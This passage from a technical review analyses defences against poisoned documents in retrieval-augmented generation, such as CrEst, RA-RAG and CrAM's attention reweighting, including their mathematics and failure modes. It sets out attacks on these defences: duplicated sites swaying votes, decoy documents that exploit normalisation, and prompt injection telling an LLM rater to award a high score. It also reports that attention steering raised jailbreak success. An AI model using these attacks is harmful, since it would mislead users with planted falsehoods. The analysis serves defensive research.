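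This equation holds if the documents deviate from the truth independently and their deviations average to zero. Write uᵢ for the deviation λᵢ − λ*. The squared distance between documents i and j is then

‖uᵢ − uⱼ‖² = ‖uᵢ‖² + ‖uⱼ‖² − 2uᵢ·uⱼ

The first two terms average to eᵢ and eⱼ. The last one averages to zero when the deviations are independent.

Three documents give three equations:

dᵢⱼ = eᵢ + eⱼ

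dᵢₖ = eᵢ + eₖ

dⱼₖ = eⱼ + eₖ

Adding the first two and subtracting the third leaves 2eᵢ, so

eᵢ = (dᵢⱼ + dᵢₖ − dⱼₖ) / 2

The formula in the paper lacks the brackets and halves only the first distance, which does not follow from its own derivation.

Suppose that documents A and B name Sam Altman as the head of OpenAI, and document C names Tim Cook. Suppose also that the squared distances are 3 between A and B, 6 between A and C, and 7 between B and C.

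| Document | Error | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (3 + 6 − 7) / 2 = 1 | 1.0 |
| B | (3 + 7 − 6) / 2 = 2 | 0.5 |
| C | (6 + 7 − 3) / 2 = 5 | 0.2 |

Now suppose that A and B name Cook, and C names Altman. If the distances are the same, the scores are too, and the only true document gets the lowest score. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that CrEst can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable. They consider this rare, citing a 2016 study of retrieval systems. It may be rare in ordinary searches, but not in an attack like *PoisonedRAG*, where planted texts filled nearly all the retrieved places.

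The scores can become less useful even before false documents form a majority. Adila and colleagues replaced the correct answer with another word of the same kind, such as a different name, in a growing share of the documents that contained it. As the share rose, the average distances among the altered and unaltered documents converged, so CrEst had less information to tell them apart.

Another difficulty is that embeddings mainly represent a text's topic. Two articles that differ only in the name of a chief executive may have more similar embeddings than two accurate articles about different events. CrEst raised accuracy in most of its tests, and documents containing the correct answer generally scored higher than those without it. But a document can lack the answer because it is irrelevant, so this comparison does not show that CrEst detects falsehoods.

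With only a few documents, the formula can also give impossible estimates. For example, a document halfway between two others might have a squared distance of 1 from each, while they have a squared distance of 4 from one another. The formula then estimates the middle document's error as (1 + 1 − 4) / 2 = −1, but a squared distance can't be negative. To reduce noise, Adila and colleagues calculate scores with several embedding models, rescale each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, and average them.

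### Tracking the record of each source

Agreement over many questions says more about a source than agreement on one. Hwang and colleagues' method, reliability-aware RAG (RA-RAG), estimates each source's reliability before users ask anything:

1. Write questions that test claims in the documents. For a page that blames COVID-19 on 5G networks, the question might be "What causes COVID-19?"
2. Have a language model answer every question separately from each source's documents. A second model changes unsupported answers to "I don't know", and a third groups answers that have the same meaning.
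3. Hold a weighted vote on each question. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
4. Calculate each source's reliability, w, as the share of its answers that match the winning answer, leaving out "I don't know".
5. Set each source's new weight to v = Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. Repeat the vote until the weights settle.

A source that matches the winning answer 1/N of the time gets a weight of zero, because picking at random among N different answers would match it as often. A source that matches less often gets a negative weight.

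In one of Hwang and colleagues' examples, the question is when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Of six simulated sources, three give no answer, two give November 2018 and one gives the correct date, November 2017. A simple majority vote picks 2018. The two sources that give 2018 have estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32, which become weights of 0.56 and 0.92, a total of 1.48. The source that gives 2017 has a reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so 2017 wins the weighted vote. RA-RAG uses the weights to combine answers, but an attention-based system could use a source's reliability as the score for each of its documents.

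In a larger simulation, nine sources each covered about 60% of the questions. Honest sources were right 90% of the time and adversaries 10%. Simple majority voting deteriorated with more than four adversaries, while RA-RAG performed much better.

The researchers also tried the method on two politicians and on an X account that posts breaking news. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each claim was true after reading up to 20 results from Google News. The researchers then compared its verdicts with PolitiFact's or, for the X account, with their own checks.

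| Source | Claims | Actual share true | Estimated reliability | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 0.165 | 0.175 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 104 | 0.606 | 0.539 | 93.2% |
| X account | 244 | 0.738 | 0.660 | 79.5% |

The estimate for the X account is fairly close even though a fifth of the verdicts were wrong, because mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel out. So a source's score can be more accurate than the individual verdicts behind it. The politicians are a favourable case, since journalists examine their claims closely and the search results may have included fact-checks of the same statements.

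Hwang and colleagues also resampled the X account's posts so that between 10% and 90% were true, and reported a correlation of 0.991 between estimated and actual reliability. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a poor checker could also produce a high correlation. If a share p of a source's claims are true, a checker that is right only 60% of the time on both true and false claims would judge 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p of them to be true. These estimates lie on a straight line, so with enough claims the correlation would be almost perfect, even though the checker would give a source whose claims are all false a score of 0.4.

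### Scoring whole documents or single claims

Scoring credibility by source gives a reliable newspaper's occasional false article the same score as its accurate ones. Scoring each document has a similar problem, because a mostly accurate article may be wrong about the one detail a question concerns, and a false one may contain useful facts. For example, Deng and colleagues' fabricated documents sometimes mention the correct answer while denying it, as in a claim that the first physics laureate was "not Roentgen, but Einstein".

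Scoring each sentence or claim would be more precise than scoring whole documents but would require many more judgements. *ConflictScore* splits an answer into claims and compares each one with every document. Of 50 errors inspected, the paper attributes 11 to documents that contradicted themselves. One article cited experts who believed that cats could read human emotions, then concluded that no scientific evidence supported the idea, so a single score would not suit both parts.

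### How attackers can raise a score

Agreement is good evidence only when sources reach their conclusions independently. CrEst assumes they do when it treats the term 2uᵢ·uⱼ as averaging to zero. If two documents repeat the same falsehood, their deviations point in the same direction and the term is positive. The distance between them is then smaller than eᵢ + eⱼ, so CrEst underestimates both errors. In the extreme case, if two documents are identical and each lies at a distance of 6 from a third, the formula gives each copy an error of (0 + 6 − 6) / 2 = 0, and therefore an infinite score.

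Copies can also decide RA-RAG's vote. Suppose one owner runs three websites that give the same false answer to every question, and they compete with two honest sources. The websites win every first-round vote three to two. Each website then gets a reliability of 1 and a weight of 5 × 1 − 1 = 4, while each honest source gets a reliability of 0 and a weight of −1. Further rounds don't change the result. If the three websites instead gave different false answers, they would split their vote and lose to the two honest sources.

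The Pravda network shows that this is a practical concern. RA-RAG does not define what counts as a source, so an operator could treat the whole network as one, but would first have to find out who runs the sites. Filtering out near-identical articles would also help, at least until the network started rewording them.

An attacker can exploit scores that depend on the publisher by faking a document's source. If a system takes the publisher's name from the document's text, the attacker only has to type a respected name. Using the web address that supplied the page prevents this, but it doesn't stop an attacker from editing Wikipedia or taking over a trusted account. Hwang and colleagues note that hacked accounts are a danger to RA-RAG because it updates its reliability estimates only periodically. An attacker could also get a high score with a website that copies accurate articles on most subjects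 and lies about one. Such a site might match the vote on 198 of 200 questions, which would give its false articles a reliability of 0.99 too.

Raters that read the text can be attacked in a different way. An attacker with access to a similar rater could keep rewriting a passage until it scored well, much as the *PoisonedRAG* attacker did with a test model. The passage also becomes part of the rater's prompt, so an attacker could add an instruction to give a high score, or text formatted like a finished review that ends with a score of 10.

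### Accurate but obscure sources

An honest source can score badly because few others cover its subject. A rater may know nothing about the subject, and a rule based on reputation may put the source in the lowest level. Hwang and colleagues criticise such rules because reputation does not necessarily reflect reliability. In CrEst, a document that corrects a common mistake is likely to lie far from the others, as a false one would.

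RA-RAG also has trouble with specialist sources, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge, because there is little to check them against. Suppose a small technical journal can answer only four of 200 test questions. It gets all four right, but general news sites repeat a popular error on two of them and outvote it. Its estimated reliability is therefore 0.5, the same as that of a website that matched the vote on 100 of 200 questions. The formula for w does not take into account how many answers the estimate is based on, and CAG's three source levels do not include "unknown". In a data void, the journal might be the only accurate source the retriever finds, and a defence that relied on this score would reduce the journal's influence.

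## Lowering the attention paid to doubtful documents

How much influence a low-scored document loses depends on how the system turns credibility scores into attention weights. CrAM does this in selected attention heads, where the document with the lowest score gets no weight, even if it scores 9 out of 10 and the others all score 10.

### CrAM's calculation

Deng and colleagues first give each token in the input a normalised score between 0 and 1. If token k belongs to document i, its normalised score is

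nₖ = (sᵢ − min S) / (max S − min S)

where sᵢ is the document's credibility score and S is the set of scores for all the retrieved documents. This is min-max normalisation, which turns the lowest score into 0 and the highest into 1. Tokens outside the documents, such as those in the question and the instructions, get a 1.

In each selected head, the program multiplies every attention weight by the normalised score of the token it falls on. It then divides each row by its new total, so that the row sums to one again. If aⱼ is the original weight on token j, the new weight is

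aⱼ* = aⱼnⱼ / Σₗ aₗnₗ

where the sum covers all the tokens in the row.

Suppose that one row gives half of its weight to a false document, 0.3 to two sound documents and 0.2 to the question. With ideal scores of 1 and 10, the calculation runs as follows:

| | False document | Sound document A | Sound document B | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Credibility score | 1 | 10 | 10 | none |
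| Normalised score | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| New weight | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The products add up to 0.5, so dividing by their total doubles everything except the false document's weight.

Estimated scores are rarely so clear-cut. If a rater gives the three documents 3, 8 and 10, the normalised scores are 0, 0.71 and 1, and the new weights are 0, 0.32 and 0.23 for the documents and 0.45 for the question. The false document still gets no weight, but about half of the weight it loses now goes to the question. Tokens outside the documents are never scaled down, so middling scores shift attention from the documents as a group to the question and the instructions.

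A document with an intermediate score can also keep more weight than the score suggests. Suppose that a document has a share w of a row and a normalised score n, and that the rest of the weight lies on tokens with a score of 1. The document's new share is

wn / (1 − w + wn)

If an attention head gives the document 90% of its weight, a normalised score of 0.5 only reduces that to 82%, and a score of 0.1 still leaves 47%. A second false document that scores slightly better than the first could therefore still receive most of a head's attention.

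The program changes every row of the selected heads, including the rows for tokens inside the documents. In those heads, the question and any later documents can no longer take in information from the lowest-scored document, and that document's own tokens can draw only on the text before it. The researchers' prompt opens with an instruction, so there is always some earlier text to receive the weight. If the prompt began with the lowest-scored document, all the products in that document's rows would be zero and the program could not rescale them.

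### An equivalent change to the matching scores

Multiplying attention weights after the softmax has the same effect as adding a number to the matching scores before it. Let zⱼ be the matching score for token j, so that the original weight is

aⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ)

When this goes into CrAM's formula, the denominator appears both above and below the line and cancels out:

aⱼ* = nⱼ exp(zⱼ) / Σₗ nₗ exp(zₗ)

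Since nⱼ = exp(ln nⱼ), the new weight is

aⱼ* = exp(zⱼ + ln nⱼ) / Σₗ exp(zₗ + ln nₗ)

This is an ordinary softmax with ln nⱼ added to each matching score. A normalised score nⱼ of 1 leaves the matching score unchanged, 0.5 lowers it by 0.69 and 0.1 lowers it by 2.3. As nⱼ approaches 0, ln nⱼ falls towards minus infinity, the value a model adds to the matching scores of later tokens to mask them. A normalised score of 0 therefore hides the whole document from that head.

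In the main CrAM experiment, ideal scores take only two values, so normalisation turns them into exactly 0 and 1 whenever the input contains both true and false documents. The selected heads then ignore the false document and attend to the true ones as usual. The experiment therefore tests selective masking with ideal scores, and tests graded reductions in attention only with estimated scores.

The equivalence also matters to programmers. The code that Deng and colleagues released changes the weights by altering the attention mask through a hook, a function that runs at a set point inside the model. According to their notes, the model multiplies the attention scores by the mask, but common transformer code adds the mask to the matching scores before the softmax. With an additive mask, the correct number to add is ln n. Adding n itself would raise the scores of the sound documents and the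 question by 1 and leave the false document's score unchanged. In the example above, the false document's weight would then fall from 0.5 to about 0.27 instead of to zero.

### Problems with the normalisation

Min-max normalisation keeps the relative spacing of the scores but discards their level. The scores 9, 10 and 10 produce the same attention weights as 1, 10 and 10. Even when every retrieved document is accurate, a trivial difference in the ratings hides one of them from the selected heads, and it may be the only one that answers the question. For example, an obscure technical journal with a score of 7 would be hidden if the other sources all scored 8 or more. When the system retrieves two documents, only their order matters, because one always gets 0 and the other 1.

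The same thing happens when all the scores are low. If three documents score 0, 1 and 2, the last gets a normalised score of 1, as though it were fully credible. If every retrieved text came from an attack like *PoisonedRAG*, CrAM would still give full weight to the highest-scoring one, even if a rater had correctly scored them all very low.

An attacker might exploit this with a decoy. Suppose that a convincing fake scores 6 beside two genuine documents with scores of 9 and 10. Its normalised score is 0, so the selected heads cannot see it. If the attacker adds an absurd document that scores 0, the decoy becomes the lowest and the fake's normalised score rises to 0.6:

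| Document | Score | Normalised without decoy | Normalised with decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy | 0 | none | 0 |
| Convincing fake | 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Genuine document A | 9 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Genuine document B | 10 | 1 | 1 |

The retriever would also have to fetch the decoy, but *PoisonedRAG* shows that this may not be difficult. The same effect can occur without an attacker if the retriever returns an obviously poor page along with a subtly wrong one.

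The formula fails in a different way when all the scores are equal. The maximum and minimum are then the same, so the formula becomes 0/0, and it has no rule for this case. Equal scores could be common. A rater that uses whole numbers from 0 to 10 may well give five Wikipedia passages the same score, a system that retrieves one document has only one score, and ideal scores are all 10 when the input contains no false documents.

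A program could handle equal scores by setting them all to 1, which would leave the attention weights unchanged. Dividing each score by 10, the top of the scale, instead of using min-max normalisation would be a more thorough remedy. Scores of 9 and 10 would become 0.9 and 1, a decoy would not affect the other documents' scores, and attention would shift from uniformly poor documents to the question and instructions. However, a false document with a score of 1 would keep a normalised score of 0.1, so in the first example its share would fall from 0.5 to 0.09 rather than to zero. Neither remedy is part of CrAM's published formula, and either could change its accuracy.

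### Heads that the change does not reach

A document hidden from some heads stays in the input. All the other heads attend to it as before, and they can pass its content to tokens that the selected heads still attend to.

CrAM scores each token by its position in the input, but by the later layers a token's vector may contain information from other parts of the input. Suppose a false document names Tim Cook as the CEO of OpenAI, and CrAM modifies an attention head in layer 20 but none in layer 5. An unmodified head in layer 5 can blend information about "Cook" into the vector for the last word of the question. In layer 20, the modified head gives the false document no weight, but the question has a normalised score of 1, so the head can still pick up "Cook" from the question's vector.

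This makes attention reweighting a weaker defense than deleting the document. That can be useful if the score is wrong or if only one sentence in the document is false, because the model can still use the document's accurate content. But the method cannot guarantee that a document with a score of 0 has no effect on the answer. The remaining effect depends largely on which attention heads the system modifies.

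### Related ways to steer attention

An earlier method made almost the same change for another purpose. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA (post-hoc attention steering approach), which lets a user highlight part of a prompt, much as a writer uses bold type. In selected attention heads, PASTA multiplies the weight on every token outside the highlighted text by a constant α = 0.01, then rescales each row of weights to sum to one. This is equivalent to multiplying the highlighted tokens' weights by 100 before rescaling, but the researchers found it more numerically stable.

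In one test, the prompt gave an old fact and a new one that replaced it, such as a change in an athlete's sport, and the researchers used PASTA to highlight the new one. Without highlighting, LLaMA-7B gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one in 58.5% of cases. PASTA raised this to 98.8%, even though the researchers had chosen the attention heads using other tasks. Putting asterisks around the new fact instead left the rate almost unchanged, at 57.7%. The test resembles RAG with conflicting documents, except that a person had already decided which statement the model should follow.

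Zhang and colleagues considered adding a constant to the highlighted weights instead of multiplying the others, but rejected this because a large constant makes the highlighted weights almost equal. If two highlighted tokens have weights of 0.3 and 0.01, the first has 30 times the weight of the second. Adding 1 to both gives 1.3 and 1.01, so the first now has only about 1.3 times the weight of the second. CrAM also multiplies weights, which preserves their ratios, so the relative importance of the words within a document stays the same unless the document's score is 0.

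They also warn against setting α to 0, which removes the rest of the context from the steered heads and damages the output. The difference between 0.01 and 0 is large in a head that hardly attends to the highlighted text. If the text receives 0.1% of the head's weight, an α of 0.01 raises this to about 9%, while an α of 0 raises it to 100%. For every question, CrAM multiplies the attention to at least one document by zero. This is less risky because the question, the instructions and usually several other documents keep some of their weight, but the risk increases when the lowest-scored document is accurate.

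CrEst, which scores documents by their similarity to one another, also multiplies attention weights by scores. Adila and colleagues write the change as

new attention on document i = sᵢ × old attention × C

where sᵢ is the average of the scores from several embedding models and C is a constant that keeps the total attention the same. They make the change through the attention mask, and the formula does not single out particular heads. Averaging softens the normalisation problem, because a document gets a score of 0 only if every embedding model puts it last.

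If C applies only to the documents, as the formula implies, the question keeps its original weight and the documents share the rest. In the first example, with scores of 0, 1 and 1, the question would stay at 0.2 and the two sound documents would get 0.53 and 0.27 instead of CrAM's 0.4 and 0.2. This may suit a system that should rely on its documents, but if all the documents were bad, the best of them would still get full influence.

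The logarithm form allows a simpler design. In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) introduce InstABoost, which adds a constant B to the matching score of every token in an instruction, in all heads and layers. This multiplies those tokens' weights by e^B before rescaling. They tried multipliers of up to 20.

They explain the effect with a simplified model of attention, in which rules from the instruction compete with rules from the rest of the input. If m instruction rules and k competing rules apply at a given step, boosting the instruction makes it harder to override by a factor of roughly

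(m·e^B + k) / (m + k)

With one instruction rule, four competing rules and a multiplier of 10, the factor is (10 + 4) / 5 = 2.8. The benefit is much smaller than the multiplier because four of the five rules are competitors. The same calculation suggests that strengthening one sound document would achieve less when many planted documents contradict it.

Boosting the instruction or the question would not give the model any information about which document is credible. In the first example, multiplying the question's weight by 5 changes the row from 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.28, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.56. The false document still has two and a half times the weight of the more heavily weighted sound document. To defend against misinformation, a system would have to vary B between documents according to their credibility, which would make it very similar to CrAM.

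Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting*, make their change earlier still, by editing the keys that the model compares with its queries. In its simplest form, the edit is

k′ = k + gPk

where k is a token's key, g sets the strength of the change, and P is a matrix that picks out the part of the key associated with relevance. To find that part, the researchers compared the keys for the same words when the prompt contained a relevant question and when it contained an irrelevant one. In some heads the keys shifted in a consistent direction. They used a standard technique for finding the main directions in data, singular value decomposition, to build P from these shifts.

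The method, called SEKA, adds g(q · Pk) / √d to the matching score between a query q and the edited key. This amount depends on the query, whereas CrAM adds the same amount for every query, so the edit is not a direct substitute for CrAM's formula. A defence based on SEKA would also still need credibility scores to decide which documents to strengthen, because relevance does not indicate truth.

| Method | Change to the matching scores | Heads |
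|---|---|---|
| PASTA | Adds ln 0.01 (−4.6) to everything outside the highlighted text | Selected |
| CrAM | Adds ln n to each document's tokens | Selected |
| CrEst | Adds the logarithm of the average score, plus ln C | None singled out |
| InstABoost | Adds a constant B to the instruction's tokens | All |
| SEKA | Adds a term that depends on the query and the key | Selected |

### Running cost and access

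Changing attention weights after the softmax can slow a model down because modern systems avoid storing those weights. They use fused kernels such as FlashAttention, which combine several operations into one program. A fused kernel calculates the matching scores, applies the softmax and blends the values one small block at a time in the processor's fastest memory. It never writes out the full matrix of attention weights, so another program can't edit it.

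The full attention matrix grows with the square of the input's length. The inputs in Li and colleagues' speed test averaged 4,362 tokens. At that length, one head has about 19 million weights, and a layer with 32 heads has about 609 million, which take up 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes each. An input of 1,000 tokens would need about a nineteenth of that, so memory use is a much less serious problem for a few short passages than for long documents.

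Li and colleagues measured the cost on Qwen3-8B, using 100 inputs and a single graphics processor:

| Method | Time per input | Peak memory, ten inputs at once |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.55 s | 27.63 GB |
| PASTA | 1.58 s | 50.75 GB |
| SEKA | 0.58 s | 27.66 GB |

PASTA nearly tripled the running time and added 23 gigabytes of memory. SEKA changes the keys before the fused kernel starts, so it added almost no running time or memory. CrAM was not timed, but a version that edits the weights after the softmax would have the same problem as PASTA.

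CrAM can work differently because the number it adds to a matching score depends only on the token, not on the query. A program needs to store only one number per token, and a fused kernel that accepts an added term could apply it block by block. If the kernel does not accept one, the program could add one coordinate to each vector instead. Each key would get √d · ln n, with a large negative number standing in for ln 0, and each query would get 1 in the selected heads and 0 in the others. If the kernel still divides by √d, this adds ln n to the matching scores in the selected heads only. This is a possible design that follows from the algebra, and its speed would depend on how efficiently the kernel handles the longer vectors.

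A faster implementation would not help customers of a closed model, because the attention calculation runs on the provider's machines. Neither PASTA nor CrAM requires changes to the model's parameters, but both must adjust attention while the model runs. The provider could do this for its customers, or offer a setting that accepts a credibility score for each document.

For closed models, Adila and colleagues put the scores into the prompt as text. They run the model once with each embedding model's set of scores, compare the answers and keep the one most similar to the others. This version usually scored higher than their attention-based one, but it needs several runs per question. An operator without access to a model's attention may therefore lose little, at least with CrEst's scores.

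### Side effects

Attention steering can make a model follow one part of its input at the expense of the rest. Zhang and colleagues asked the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J to read a short biography and state the person's occupation in JSON, a structured data format. When PASTA steered attention toward the instruction, the share of answers in valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but the share that also gave the right occupation fell from 25.1% to 18.6%. LLaMA-7B improved on both measures, so this loss of accuracy depends on the model.

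Guardieiro and colleagues observed a more extreme case with SpotLight, a method that strengthens an instruction whenever its share of the attention falls below a target. They told Llama-3-8B to sound sad and asked it how it defined art. With a target of 0.2, it gave a mournful but relevant answer. With a target of 0.4, it described its sadness and did not answer the question. InstABoost stayed on topic even with a multiplier of 19, which the researchers attribute to its constant boost. SpotLight's boost grows when the instruction receives less attention, so it can suppress the rest of the input more.

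Guardieiro and colleagues also found that InstABoost can weaken a model's safeguards. Instructions designed to make Llama-3-8B answer harmful requests never worked without steering, but they succeeded 59% of the time with InstABoost. Anyone who can steer a model's attention can strengthen a malicious instruction as easily as a legitimate one, so providers have a reason to restrict such access.

The closest of these tests to RAG had Qwen3 models answer questions from 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer. Li and colleagues used PASTA to highlight either the middle passages or all of them. Both versions generally lowered exact match compared with the unsteered model, at all three model sizes. Highlighting the middle passages with SEKA improved the answers when the correct passage was among them, but highlighting every passage sometimes made the middle ones harder to use. The highlighted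 passages were chosen by position, not credibility, and most were irrelevant. The results suggest that strengthening attention to large groups of documents can make answers worse, but the experiment did not test suppressing one false document.

Steering may also interfere with reasoning about a text, though the evidence is slight. In *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) increased two Llama 2 chat models' attention to the user's text by changing one head in each layer. The 13-billion-parameter model became better at finding a sentence hidden in a long passage, with recall rising from 92.1% to 93.8%. On DROP, which requires models to add, count or sort facts from a passage, its score fell from 46.20 to 45.84, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 44.22 to 44.16. Wang and colleagues suggest that steering may impair other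 abilities, but differences this small could be due to chance.

The strength of a change to attention helps determine how many heads can safely receive it. Suppose a head gives highlighted text only 1% of its weight because it normally does some other job. InstABoost with a multiplier of 5 raises that to about 5%, which leaves the head working much as before. PASTA raises it to 50%, which disrupts whatever the head was doing. This may explain why InstABoost works in all heads, whereas LLaMA-7B did worse on the JSON task when Zhang and colleagues applied PASTA to every head than it did without steering. CrAM's effect depends on the low-scored document's share of the attention. Hiding a document that has 1% of a head's weight barely changes the other weights, but hiding one that has 99% multiplies them by 100.

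## Choosing which attention heads to change

CrAM changes only some of a model's attention heads and finds them by experiment. Deng and colleagues give the model questions together with a false document, hide that document from one head at a time, and record how much less likely the wrong answer becomes. When the model answers new questions, CrAM modifies the heads that made the most difference.

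### Measuring one head's effect

The method adapts causal tracing, which identifies the parts of a model that produce a given answer by disturbing its internal vectors and measuring how the answer's probability changes. Deng and colleagues disturb attention heads instead, using CrAM's own reweighting formula:

1. Take a question, several sound documents, and one false document that supports a known wrong answer.
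2. Run the model normally and record the probability of the wrong answer, P₀.
3. Give the false document a credibility score of 0 and every sound document a 1. Reweight the attention in one head only, run the model again, and record the new probability, P₁.
4. Calculate the head's indirect effect, P₀ − P₁.
5. Repeat this for every question in a calibration set, a small group of questions kept apart from the test, and average the results.

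After doing this for every head, the program ranks the heads from the largest average effect to the smallest. Here is the calculation for three heads and two questions, with invented probabilities:

| | P₀ | P₁ for head A | P₁ for head B | P₁ for head C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Question 2 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Average indirect effect | | 0.18 | 0.02 | −0.04 |

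Head A ranks first. Hiding the false document from head C makes the wrong answer more likely, which could happen if that head normally helps the model compare the false document with the others.

The average uses absolute drops in the probability of the wrong answer, so it depends mostly on questions where the false document had already made that answer likely. A drop from 0.90 to 0.60 counts as 0.30, while a drop from 0.020 to 0.001 counts as only 0.019, even though it nearly eliminates the wrong answer.

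The indirect effect is also calculated without considering the correct answer. A head could therefore rank highly because modifying it makes the model write nonsense, which also lowers the probability of the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in PASTA, their method for highlighting part of a prompt, by steering each head separately and ranking the heads by how well the model then performs the task. CrAM uses accuracy only after ranking the heads, to set how many to modify.

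### How many heads to modify

Deng and colleagues randomly drew 100 calibration questions from each of their two datasets, Natural Questions and TriviaQA. They used another 100 from each as a validation set to choose how many heads to modify. They counted the heads with a positive average effect, then tried modifying between one and two times that many, starting from the top of the ranking. They kept the number that gave the best exact-match and F1 scores.

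Llama3-8B has 1,024 heads, and their effects roughly follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with most close to zero. If about half are positive, the range runs from around 500 heads to all 1,024. Choosing more than the minimum means including heads that had no effect or a harmful one when modified alone. The paper does not give the number finally chosen, but the "selected heads" are probably at least half of the total.

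The exact number of heads changed seems to matter little. In tests of Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, accuracy dropped sharply when the number was near 0 or 1,024 but changed only slightly in between. This suggests that the heads at the top of the ranking provide most of the benefit, those at the bottom cause most of the harm, and the hundreds in the middle make little difference.

A validation set of 100 questions is too small to identify the exact number of heads to change. If a model answers 35 of them correctly, the standard error of its score is about 5 points, although testing every candidate on the same questions makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise. Changing the number of calibration questions altered exact match by at most 4 points.

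PASTA works best with far fewer heads. Zhang and colleagues recommend steering 50 to 150, and LLaMA-7B, which also has 1,024 heads, did best with 50 to 100. When more heads were steered, the model followed the highlighted instruction more closely, but its answers became less accurate and less fluent. CrAM can probably change more heads because it barely alters many of them.

Deng and colleagues have published the average effect of individual heads in their code repository. Head 14 in layer 30 of Llama3 has an average effect of 0.508 on Natural Questions, but the accompanying notes do not specify the scale. If this is a difference in probability, hiding the false document from that one head makes the wrong answer 51 percentage points less likely on average, which would be remarkable because most effects are close to zero. If it is a difference in the natural logarithm of the probability, hiding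 the document typically reduces the wrong answer's probability by about 40% in relative terms.

### Selected heads compared with all heads

To test whether selection helps, Deng and colleagues compared CrAM with a version that modifies every head and with ordinary RAG, which modifies none. Each input contained four Wikipedia passages and one false document, with ideal credibility scores. These are the exact-match scores on Natural Questions:

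| Model | Selected heads | All heads | No heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 36.9 | 22.4 | 16.0 |
| Llama2-13B | 33.6 | 29.5 | 11.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 29.1 | 27.2 | 10.5 |

Selecting heads gave the highest score for all three models, but how much it helped varied. For Llama3-8B, modifying every head gained 6.4 points over ordinary RAG, and selecting heads added another 14.5. For Qwen1.5-7B, modifying every head gained 16.7 points, and selection added only 1.9. Modifying every head achieved 90% of CrAM's total gain for Qwen and 81% for Llama2-13B, but only 31% for Llama3-8B.

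The pattern on TriviaQA was similar. Selection added 12.9 points for Llama3-8B, 2.3 for Qwen and 0.4 for Llama2-13B. An operator using Qwen or Llama2-13B could skip calibration and lose little accuracy, at least on questions like these.

The low score for Llama3-8B with all heads modified is hard to explain from the formula. If every head in every layer gives the false document zero attention, no later token can receive information from it. The question comes after all the documents in the prompt, so the model should answer almost as if the false document were absent, apart from a gap in the numbering of token positions.

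On Natural Questions, Qwen and Llama2-13B scored about the same with all heads modified as with only the four Wikipedia passages. Qwen scored 27.2 with all heads modified and 27.6 with the four passages, and Llama2-13B scored 29.5 and 28.9. Llama3-8B, however, scored 22.4 with all heads modified and 33.1 with the four passages. The model may be unusually sensitive to the gap in positions, or the program may not have hidden the document completely, since it worked by altering the attention mask. Until someone explains this 10.7-point difference, the Llama3-8B result is weak evidence that selecting heads is necessary.

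### Setup cost

Calibration runs the model once for each head on each question. Deng and colleagues report that testing every head of Llama3-8B on one question takes two minutes on an A40 data-centre graphics processor, or about 0.12 seconds per head. Each run is short because it only computes the probability of a known answer, without generating one.

The reported total time is less than 43 minutes per dataset, with 20 minutes for ten calibration questions and 23 minutes for trying ten different numbers of heads on 75 validation questions. However, the main experiments used 100 questions for each stage. At the same speed, calibration would take 200 minutes and validation about 31, or nearly four hours in total.

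Both estimates are modest for a one-time job, and the researchers present the method as much quicker than fine-tuning. They defend the smaller calibration set by pointing out that ten questions already gave good results. The estimates don't include preparing the questions and false documents, and an operator would have to repeat the process after switching models.

### Heads that work together

Ranking heads by their separate effects can underrate heads that do the same job. Suppose two heads both copy "Cook" from a false document, and the probability of the wrong answer is 0.60. Hiding the document from either head alone lowers this only to 0.58, because the other still supplies the name. Hiding it from both lowers it to 0.20. The ranking would use each head's indirect effect of 0.02, although their combined effect is 0.40.

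Conversely, heads' separate effects can add up to more than the actual gain when the heads work in sequence, with one passing "Cook" to another. If blocking either head broke the chain, each would get full credit for the same improvement.

The validation step partly makes up for these problems because it measures the accuracy of whole groups of heads. Modifying hundreds of heads also makes it more likely that both members of a duplicate pair are included. However, the program only tests groups taken from the top of one ranking, so it cannot find a head near the bottom that would work well with one from the top. Testing every possible combination of 1,024 heads would be impossible.

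### From calibration questions to real ones

Calibration needs a wrong answer for each question, since the indirect effect is a change in that answer's probability. For factual questions, researchers can easily supply one by building each false document around a chosen answer. After calibration, CrAM needs only a measure of each document's credibility, and nobody has to identify the false claims.

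The selected heads may still depend on the kind of falsehood in the calibration set. An article that states a wrong name gives the model something to copy, but one that misleads by omitting a fact or making a poor argument sound rigorous may influence the answer through other heads. An operator could calibrate on several kinds of misleading document, but would have to anticipate what an attacker might write.

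Choosing heads is also harder when answers are long. The prompts in the CrAM experiments ask for "one or few words", so the program can calculate the probability of a single wrong answer such as "Tim Cook". In a report on OpenAI, the same error could appear as "Apple's chief executive" or be implied across several sentences. The probability of one phrase would then miss much of the false document's influence. The program could instead have the model write complete answers and check them for the false claim, but testing each head would then take much longer.

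Deng and colleagues selected heads separately for Natural Questions and TriviaQA and tested each selection on other questions from the same dataset. Their results show that the selections carry over to new questions of the same type, but not whether heads chosen for trivia would work for medical or legal questions.

PASTA offers better evidence about transfer between tasks. Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads of LLaMA-7B on about 1,000 examples from each task and kept those that ranked highly on every one. They then compared this selection with one that left out the task being tested:

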